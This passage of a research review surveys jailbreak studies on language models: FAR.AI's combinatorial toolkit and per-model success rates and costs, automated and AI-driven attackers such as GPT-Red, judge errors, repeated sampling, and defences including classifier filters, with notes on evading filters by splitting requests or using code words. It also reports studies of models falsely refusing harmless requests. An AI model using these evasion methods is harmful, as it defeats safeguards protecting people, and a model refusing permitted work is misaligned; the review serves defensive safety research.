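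They call a finished prompt a variant, which has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and possibly a follow-up. Switching each of the 21 augmentations on or off gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, settings for each core strategy. The 23 core strategies together give about 48 million, before adding a transformation or follow-up. After excluding combinations that don't fit together, the researchers counted more than 100 million variants. The limit of one transformation reflects the problem Bugnot and colleagues encountered, since chains of transformations tend to produce text the model can't interpret.

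They drew 1,000 variants at random from this space. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, built another 500 from the same components. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to a model's replies.

The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information and half stated a harmful aim more openly. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. These baselines are so low that any high success rate must come from the jailbreak.

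Testing every variant on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so the researchers first screened each variant on eight requests per domain. They kept it for a given model and domain if it worked on at least half. The remaining variants were tested on 24 new requests, again with a threshold of half, and those that passed were tested on all 72. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. This procedure should discard few good variants, because one with a 75% success rate has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen.

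### Results for four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert set was half the size of the random one, so the counts understate the benefit of expertise. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% of random variants. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.2% of the expert's variants were universal, about 26 times the 1.8% of random ones. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains more often, while most jailbreaks from random search worked in only one.

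Robustness also improved unevenly between versions. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues checked these judgments against human labels for 600 replies. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

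Such a high miss rate matters when the threshold is 75%. If the judge missed successes evenly, a variant that worked on every request would score only about 76%. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, such a variant would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. The random search may therefore have found no universal jailbreaks for biology partly because the judge missed successes.

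But the misses can't have been spread that evenly, since hundreds of variants passed the threshold in other domains and ten passed it in biology on Grok 4.3. The misses don't readily explain the gap between companies either. The researchers also checked 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two companies whose models resisted the jailbreaks, and found no real jailbreaks after review. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, but the ranking looks sound.

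The human labellers asked whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to check, but nobody tested whether the instructions would work. An answer could therefore pass the judge and still be wrong. The study measures how often safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would gain.

### What the dollar figures measure

Each cost in the table is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This counts ten small variations on one idea as ten discoveries. It also doesn't quite match an attacker's cost, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it.

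Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, in which the attacker tries candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate.

The number of candidates depends on how common universal jailbreaks are, with an adjustment for near-duplicates that share most of their components. The attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Candidates that survive get a full test on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. If *s* is the share that survives the screen, the average number of attempts per candidate is

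8 + *s* × (103 − 8).

If one candidate in 20 survives, for example, the attacker needs about 13 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

On this estimate, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Without the cheap screen, the costs rise to $719–$954 for Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the screen therefore spends most of the money testing bad candidates, and screening avoids much of that expense.

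The cost estimates depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain at $24, while the more careful estimate is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single cost estimate.

These prices exclude the cost of building the toolkit. They also depend on what a company charges for its model, so raising that charge would make the model look better defended even if its safeguards stayed the same. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which model is harder to jailbreak.

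### What no successes can show

Testing 1,000 variants without a success sounds reassuring, but the toolkit can produce over 100 million. Suppose a fraction *f* of all the variants are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest fraction that the result leaves plausible at the 95% confidence level:

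*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the answer is close to 3 divided by the number of draws. In a space of 100 million variants, 0.3% is about 300,000, so the random search can't rule out that 300,000 working variants exist for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The true number could also be zero, since 0.3% is an upper bound. If the tests recognised only half of all universal jailbreaks, the bound would double to 0.6%.

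The expert's 500 failures can't simply be added to the calculation, because the expert did not choose those variants at random. But they are stronger evidence than the failures of random variants, because the same expert-chosen variants worked well on the other two models. If expert choice improved the odds twelvefold on these models, as it did on Grok, the bound would fall to about 0.05%, or 50,000 variants. It may not have, because the expert's experience may be a poor guide to what works against stronger safeguards.

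These results cover only the 67 components and the ways the toolkit can combine them. They leave out new techniques and adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues excluded as too expensive to run on so many variants, while noting that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

FAR.AI therefore presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a floor, and passing it does not certify that a model is secure. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak built from these components reliably gets usable help in the five domains. A model that fails can be broken by attacks that other companies' deployed models already resist.

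### Choice and number

The expert had no components that the random search lacked, so the gains on Grok and Gemini came from choosing better among the same 67. Timm and colleagues examined this by calculating the marginal lift of each component *c* in the random set:

lift(*c*) = success rate of variants with *c* − success rate of variants without *c*.

Because the random search included components independently, this difference is a reasonable estimate of what each one added on average. The five components that the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had negligible or negative lift. Adding a component can therefore make a prompt worse, even when it comes from a collection of promising techniques.

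A component that raises success rates only slightly on average might still help substantially when combined with one particular other component. A component's effect also varied with the target. Some components raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

The expert and the random search nevertheless found the same weak points. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini by success rate, once for each set of variants. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weaknesses more effective but did not uncover different ones. This is plausible, but ten points from two models are a small sample, and some of the agreement may reflect that Grok was easier to jailbreak than Gemini overall.

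The high success rates of the expert's variants are compatible with the mostly negative results for pairs of rewrites. Part of the difference may come from how the components were combined. Bugnot and colleagues rewrote the whole prompt a second time, which could erase the first rewriting. In FAR.AI's toolkit, an augmentation is placed beside the request and can leave the other components intact. The expert's selection and the different models may also explain part of the difference.

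Combining components can make a jailbreak much stronger, but which ones an attacker combines matters more than how many. The evidence supports this narrower claim rather than the one from 2023. Random combinations mostly failed even on the two vulnerable models, and in the small study of gpt-oss-20b, a well-chosen pair did as well as all three techniques together. This helps explain why a prompt's length predicted success so weakly in the earlier collections.

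None of these studies tested the effect of the number of components by adding equally good ones one at a time. FAR.AI's random variants would allow a first test, because they contain different numbers of augmentations. Comparing success rates by number of components, separately for those with positive and negative lift, would show whether adding more good components keeps raising the success rate or eventually lowers it.

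## Why robust jailbreak prompts are hard to generate automatically

FAR.AI's random search assembled prompts from components people had already invented, and the 2023 proposal to break old prompts into parts and alter them would have done much the same. Researchers have since built software that writes new prompts and improves them by testing them on a model.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers commonly make models more robust by rewarding them for resisting attacks collected from human testers, other language models or real attackers. These collections are small, so a model can learn to resist the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A program that kept producing new attacks would give defenders fresh training data and harder tests. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, for this purpose, using about as much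 computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

A robust jailbreak prompt must produce useful answers on most repeated tries, for many requests and on many models, and keep doing so after later patches.

### The search problem

Let *L* be the target model, *D* a set of prohibited requests, and τ a jailbreak that turns a plain request *P* into the prompt τ(*P*). An automatic search looks for

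τ\* = argmax over τ of (1/|*D*|) Σ Pr[*L*(τ(*P*)) answers *P*],

where the sum runs over every request *P* in *D*. The probability reflects how reliably the jailbreak works over repeated tries, and the average covers many requests. Averaging over several models as well would cover the demand for many models, and grading the quality of each answer would cover usefulness. Patches have no such remedy, because a search can't query a model that doesn't exist yet.

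Automated searches for jailbreak prompts fall into three main families. Gradient-guided methods use the target model's weights to estimate which changes to the text would make a compliant reply more likely. Mutation methods alter existing prompts and keep the versions that score best. In model-written attacks, one language model writes prompts for another and revises them based on the replies.

All of these methods search an enormous space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings of just 20 tokens. Many different strings may work, so size alone doesn't make the search hopeless. A greater difficulty is that text is discrete. A token can't be adjusted slightly to see whether the result improves, only replaced with another, and replacing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence. Wallace and colleagues also note that methods which optimise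 strings directly often need the target model's weights and many queries, and that the resulting strings transfer poorly to new models.

### Refusals carry little information

A search improves by comparing prompts that did better with prompts that did worse. If the target refuses them all, every prompt scores zero and the search can't tell which are better. If one prompt in 10,000 works and the search tries 64 at a time, the chance that a batch contains any success is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%, so more than 99% of batches give the attacker no useful information.

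In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts for two open-weight targets, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They chose requests about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs for which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed. Training directly against the target produced successful jailbreaks for only one of the twelve combinations of request and target.

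An existing method, which estimates progress using a less cautious copy of the target, did little better when the researchers trained on one request at a time. In 40 of 48 runs, the attacking model never stopped refusing to write jailbreak prompts, and all 40 scored zero in the final test. The immediate obstacle was therefore the attacker's safety training rather than the target's. But even when the researchers removed the attacker's refusals in a follow-up on one request, two of three runs still scored zero and the third succeeded 7.8% of the time.

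The same method worked well when the researchers trained the attacker on eight requests together, with every run succeeding at least half the time. On 39 requests left out of training, the attacker's success rate averaged 60.0% against Gemma and 62.8% against gpt-oss-120b. The easier requests likely gave the attacker some early successes to learn from, so covering many requests can make the search easier.

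The researchers' own method had some success in all twelve single-request combinations, with average success rates from under 1% to 61%. It needs access to the target's weights, so outsiders can't apply it directly to a closed commercial model. The trained attackers also write a new prompt for each request, so they are reusable sources of jailbreaks rather than a way to find one prompt that works on everything.

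### Judges that reward failures

The search formula assumes that someone can tell whether a reply answers the request. In practice an automated judge decides, and the search maximises the judge's score. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. One model still appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

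The best current judges are fairly accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 replies in one set and 95.2% of the 330 in the other, which were the replies without refusals that Huang and colleagues had labelled.

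Even this accuracy can be inadequate when real successes are rare, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the replies flagged as jailbreaks. Mu's figures for the 330 replies imply that JADES caught 67 of 73 real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 10 of 257 failures, so 87% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of the replies had been real jailbreaks, about 19% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates. The false-alarm rate would be lower in a search that mostly produces plain refusals, since these are easy to recognise.

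*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a severe case of a judge flagging harmless replies as jailbreaks. In a blind human audit of 500 replies, only 14% of the jailbreaks that Granite Guardian had flagged against the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were harmful. The share was 79% for a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, and 88% for replies that both judges had flagged. Changing the judge could therefore eliminate most of the apparent successes.

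Judges also miss real jailbreaks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 labelled replies. The HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, close to Biroli's figure. Three small general-purpose models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, perhaps partly because Gao did not tune their instructions. Adding one sentence of refusal before an unchanged harmful reply also reversed between 39% and 88% of those three models' correct verdicts.

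Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but ignores missed successes. A full correction also divides by recall, the share of real successes that the judge finds:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall.

For the HarmBench classifier, the correction factor is 0.835 ÷ 0.974, or about 0.86. For the weakest general-purpose judge, it is 0.889 ÷ 0.059, so the true rate would be about 15 times the reported rate. These factors hold only for Gao's replies, because precision changes with the share of replies that are real successes.

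A search makes judging errors worse because it keeps the replies the judge scores highest, including those it scores wrongly. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failures will produce at least one false success 99.4% of the time. Using 6,642 human labels, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that attacks which sample many replies and keep the highest-scoring one owed much of their apparent success to false successes.

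They also found that four judges performed only slightly better than chance on average, which seems to contradict Mu's results. Much of the difference arises because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the collection contained unusually many misleading cases. This result therefore understates how well the judges do on ordinary replies, but it is relevant to automatic searches, which tend to collect misleading cases.

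### What repeated sampling adds

Some automatic attacks barely search and just try repeatedly. If a prompt works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that this arithmetic had distorted published comparisons. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established gradient-guided attack, but the new method kept the best of 392 replies per request while the older one got a single reply.

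They then sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and many of the requests were mild. But a search that keeps the best of 50 replies needs to succeed more often than sending the plain request 50 times before its success can be attributed to its prompts.

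Measured success usually grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because requests differ in difficulty. For a whole set of requests, the success rate after *k* tries is

1 − average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *p* is each request's own chance per try. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none. The average chance is still 2%, but 100 tries now break only 49% of the requests, and no number of tries will break more than half.

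In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derive the shape of the curve from the hardest requests. After *k* tries, the requests that remain unbroken are mostly those with a chance below about 1/*k*. If the share of such requests shrinks as a power of 1/*k*, the unbroken share is roughly

*C* × *k*^(−ν),

where *C* and ν are constants. With ν = 0.5, for example, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many tries. A strong attack on a weak model can give even the hardest request some minimum chance of succeeding. That adds a factor of *e*^(−μ*k*), so the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. The researchers saw the slow pattern when they attacked a stronger GPT model and the fast one when they attacked Llama 3.2 3B.

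Biroli disputes both parts of this account. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent ν rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after hundreds, instead of staying constant. Biroli also attributes the late exponential fall to the small size of the test sets. Once only the hardest of *n* requests remains, the unbroken share is about (1 − *p*)ᵏ ÷ *n*, which falls exponentially for any model. Smaller samples of requests entered this stage sooner, as they should if this explanation is right. However, Biroli tested random changes to the prompts, while Halder and colleagues tested optimised attacks, so a strong attack may still create a real minimum chance.

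Biroli's alternative treats each request as having a fixed resistance α, and each random variation of it as adding a barrier η. At temperature *T*, the chance of a harmful reply is

*p* = min(1, *e*^(−α − η/*T*)).

Repeated replies to one variation share the same η, so they are not independent tries of the attack as a whole. A new variation can lower the barrier, but another reply to the same variation can't. Biroli fitted this model to at most 100 variations per request and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those of a leading alternative were off by 1.7 and 1.9. With stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests never broke.

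Repeated sampling can therefore extract many individual answers, but it doesn't meet the demand for repeated tries.

### The jailbreak tax

A reply can also satisfy a good judge and still be wrong. Few people can check instructions for making a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured usefulness on harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to overcome the refusals, and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

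(*U*₀ − *U*ⱼ) ÷ *U*₀,

where *U*₀ is the original model's accuracy and *U*ⱼ is the accuracy of the answers it gives under the jailbreak. Refusals don't count in *U*ⱼ, so the tax measures only the quality of the replies that got through. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

Across eight jailbreaks, tested mainly on Llama 3.1 models, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was largest on mathematics for methods that use another language model to rewrite the prompt. Some jailbreaks that succeeded just as often had much lower taxes. The best ones restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so training the models to refuse had not itself removed the ability.

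A year later, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss on stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points.

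Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that used ciphers, which the stronger models could decode more reliably. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens added and the loss of accuracy. Complexity therefore reduces accuracy even when a prompt gets past the safeguards, but it does so less in more capable models.

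Both studies found some jailbreaks with almost no jailbreak tax, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. The newer study shows that the average tax has also become small for a very capable model, at least on multiple-choice questions. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues kept the best score from ten ways of asking. An attacker who can't check the answers couldn't do that.

Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, some of the jailbreaks cut performance on an agentic task by an average of 40%. But the loss can be small on long tasks too, since the jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's performance on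 cybersecurity tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack on the filters around three Claude models. The attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%, and the filters let through 92–100% of its exchanges on 25 harmful biology requests. A filter would also let through an exchange in which the model refused, so the second figure is not a success rate. Still, this is strong evidence that software can find text that passes a well-built filter without making the model much less capable.

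### AI systems as attackers

General-purpose models can also jailbreak other models without special training. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with no further human help. The study used 70 harmful requests. When the researchers put these directly to the targets, the most compliant target gave a reply with the maximum harm score to only 4.3% of them.

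The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the maximum harm score. For individual targets, with results still pooled over all four attackers, the share of requests that received such a reply was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.4% for GPT-4o, 32.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.9% (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet.

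Success also depended on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.9%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An attacking model thus needs more than general ability. But the study shows that someone with no expertise in jailbreaking could obtain harmful answers from several widely used models of 2025.

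*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) relates an attacker's success to the difference in ability between the two models. It measures ability by the share of questions that each answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With logit(*x*) = log[*x*/(1 − *x*)], the typical relationship is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

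When the attacking and target models are equally capable, attacks succeed about 31% of the time. An attacker with a capability score of 80% would succeed about 71% of the time against a target with a score of 60%, but only about 8% of the time if the roles were swapped. If the trend holds, any given attacker will become less effective as targets improve, and eventually so will human testers.

But ability can't explain all the variation. Llama 3.1 70B is older and smaller than DeepSeek-V3, yet it resisted the same attackers far better. Safety training differs between developers, and a benchmark of general ability doesn't measure it.

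Specialised training makes attackers stronger still. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and GPT-Red found working attacks in more of them than the human competitors had. It also manipulated a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into selling goods for 50 cents. These results are for prompt injection. GPT-Red's training also included jailbreaks for harmful content, but the main results don't establish how good it is at those.

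### New models and patches

GPT-Red's results also give rare evidence of how an automatic attacker responds when a developer patches against it. OpenAI trained attacking and defending models at the same time. The attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when it found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was gaining general skill as well as replacing strategies that had stopped working.

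Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine models. When they tried the attacks that worked on each model against the other eight, the attacks often failed. The attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each target, which makes it more effective but any single prompt it writes less robust.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts, although it had reliably broken every earlier model up to GPT-5.5. Part of this gain may be specific to GPT-Red, since GPT-5.6 had trained against it. The training also generalised, though unevenly, to types of attack and scenario that OpenAI had kept out of it, where GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts.

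An outside attacker is at a further disadvantage because OpenAI could let GPT-Red practise on its models before release, with detailed feedback, and train them on whatever it found. Once a jailbreak prompt is public, the developer can train on that too, as OpenAI probably did with the DAN family in 2023.

### Which demands automation now meets

Automated methods have made the most progress in handling many requests and getting useful answers. Trained attackers can handle dozens of unfamiliar requests on open-weight models such as Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and they succeed on more than half of single tries, as scored by an automated judge. FAR.AI's random search succeeded against the commercial models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most capable models, the best jailbreaks reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

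The need for repeated tries is still a problem for any attack that samples until something works. Automatic attackers can break many models, but mostly by writing new prompts for each. None of these studies showed that a generated prompt kept working through a series of patches.

This helps explain why jailbreaks remain hard to prevent even though robust jailbreak prompts can be hard to generate. A robust prompt has to work nearly everywhere and keep working, but an attacker who can easily generate a new prompt whenever the old one fails doesn't need a robust one.

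## Preventing jailbreaks in practice: retraining, filters and monitoring

A useful defence has to stop both known jailbreak prompts and ones that nobody has written yet. Liu and colleagues proposed defending the model, its input and its output. Developers now work on all three and also monitor the model's internal activations. Each defence misses some kinds of prompt structure, and most require extra computing power, cause false refusals, or both.

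### Training a model to rank its instructions

The most direct fix is to train the model on more kinds of jailbreak. This works best for the kinds included in training. For example, safety examples in mixed grammatical forms taught a model to refuse hypothetical requests. Nobody can list every form a request might take, so researchers have also looked for training methods that depend less on having examples of each one.

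One option is to retrain the model to follow the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of roles that settles conflicts between instructions. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a set of such conflicts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for following the higher-ranking instruction. Training GPT-5 Mini on them raised its score on a separate test of conflicts between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95, while its score on a set of difficult science questions stayed at 0.83. The trained model also better resisted types of attack absent from the training, including fake system messages.

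*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds 9,544 examples in which two instructions operate on each other. For example, the system message might ask for a translation of the user's message, while the user's message asks for a summary of the system message. Two models trained to prefer the system's instruction followed the hierarchy better, and their scores on eight tests of ordinary usefulness changed little.

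The training works less well for text from tools. McCauley and Kan (2026) found in *IH-Benchmark* that models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 84.6% of conflicts between system and user, but only 69.6% of conflicts between user and tool. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second.

Ranking instructions helps most against prompts that claim authority, such as the privilege-escalation prompts of 2023. A customer who asks for the bakery's ginger biscuit recipe in a poem claims no authority, and the assistant still has to recognise the request. Even when a prompt does claim authority, the model has to work out who is speaking, and Ye and colleagues found that models do this more by style than by role tags.

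### Building more than one refusal mechanism

Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal in current models is fail-open, like a lock that opens when the power goes out, because removing a single direction from the activations is enough to stop it. They found that six existing jailbreak methods all weakened activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Other directions may also affect refusal, but they did not preserve it when this one failed.

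Their remedy is to make the model learn to refuse in several independent ways:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with any directions found earlier, whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse these prompts anyway, which forces it to develop a new mechanism.
4. Repeat with the new mechanism.

If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, the second step replaces each activation vector *h* with

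*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

On harmless prompts, the training removes nothing and penalises the model for drifting from the original model's predictions, which discourages it from refusing everything.

Across five models and the six jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, and the models still answered 88.5% of the benign test prompts. Robustness is easier to achieve if false refusals don't matter. On Llama 2 7B, a competing method cut the average success rate from 14.2% to 2.2%, but it also cut the share of harmless lookalike prompts the model answered from 72% to 30%.

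The extra mechanisms all lead from recognising harm to refusing, so they may not help when a prompt hides the harm, as the code prompts in *HARC* did. The six attacks also predate the defence, and their designers had no reason to target several refusal directions at once.

### How surface cues cause false refusals

Two studies from 2026 traced false refusals to the contents of safety training data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmful training example also contains harmless material. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents mentions an office, a cabinet and documents, and may begin by politely asking for help. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the harmless parts can come to trigger refusals too.

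To test this, the researchers used a language model to remove the harmful intent from the training requests while keeping everything else. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary harmless examples to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 71.4%, and the rate fell to 45.4% when the requests were reworded to resemble the training data less.

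They then used the cleaned-up requests as harmless training examples. The Llama 3 model had refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples, but it refused only 1.0% when trained with 248 of the matched examples. However, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and the model still refused 59.2% of the hardest harmless lookalikes. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the rates are approximate, but the fall from 95.8% to 1.0% is too large for this to matter much.

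Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the wording of refusals in safety training data. A typical refusal starts with a stock apology and then gives a reason. They trained base models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones, and varied which part of the refusal the safety examples contained. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when the examples had both parts, and 71% when they had only the reason. It answered 80% when the reason also named the specific act requested.

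Dropping the apology had little effect on safety. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Across four sets of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded on average 20% of the time without the apology and 21% with it. Kim and Kim infer that a stock apology leads the model to link refusal to superficial features of the prompt, while a reason leads it to attend to the prompt's meaning.

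False refusals and jailbreaks therefore have a common cause. A model that has learned to refuse in response to certain cues will refuse a harmless prompt that contains them, and may answer a harmful prompt that lacks them. Better training data could reduce both errors, so making a model more robust does not always make it less helpful.

### Filters on the input and output

Filters sit outside the model, so a developer can update them without retraining it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented design, which Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and prohibited, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals.

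A language model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers in each category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and applies known jailbreaks, and another model writes new ones. Anthropic trains the filters on the results, and on a large pool of ordinary conversations to limit false alarms. When a new threat appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new data.

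Besides an input filter, the design has an output filter that estimates, after each token *t*, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as

P(harmful | first *t* tokens) > threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten prohibited questions. No jailbreak produced answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. One report seemed to show a jailbreak that did, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept releasing up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

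The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version that blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version refused 0.38 percentage points more of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the cheaper version, so the 2025 results don't show that a single system was both practical and resistant to determined attackers.

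### Judging the question and answer together

Later testing found two kinds of structure that this design missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, so that the input filter never received it in one piece. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. For example, if the bakery's customer and the assistant agree on code names for the ingredients, an output filter without access to that agreement won't detect that the answer is about ginger biscuits.

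These disguises also make the model less accurate. On difficult science questions, one attack cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. The large gap between the two results worried the researchers, because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

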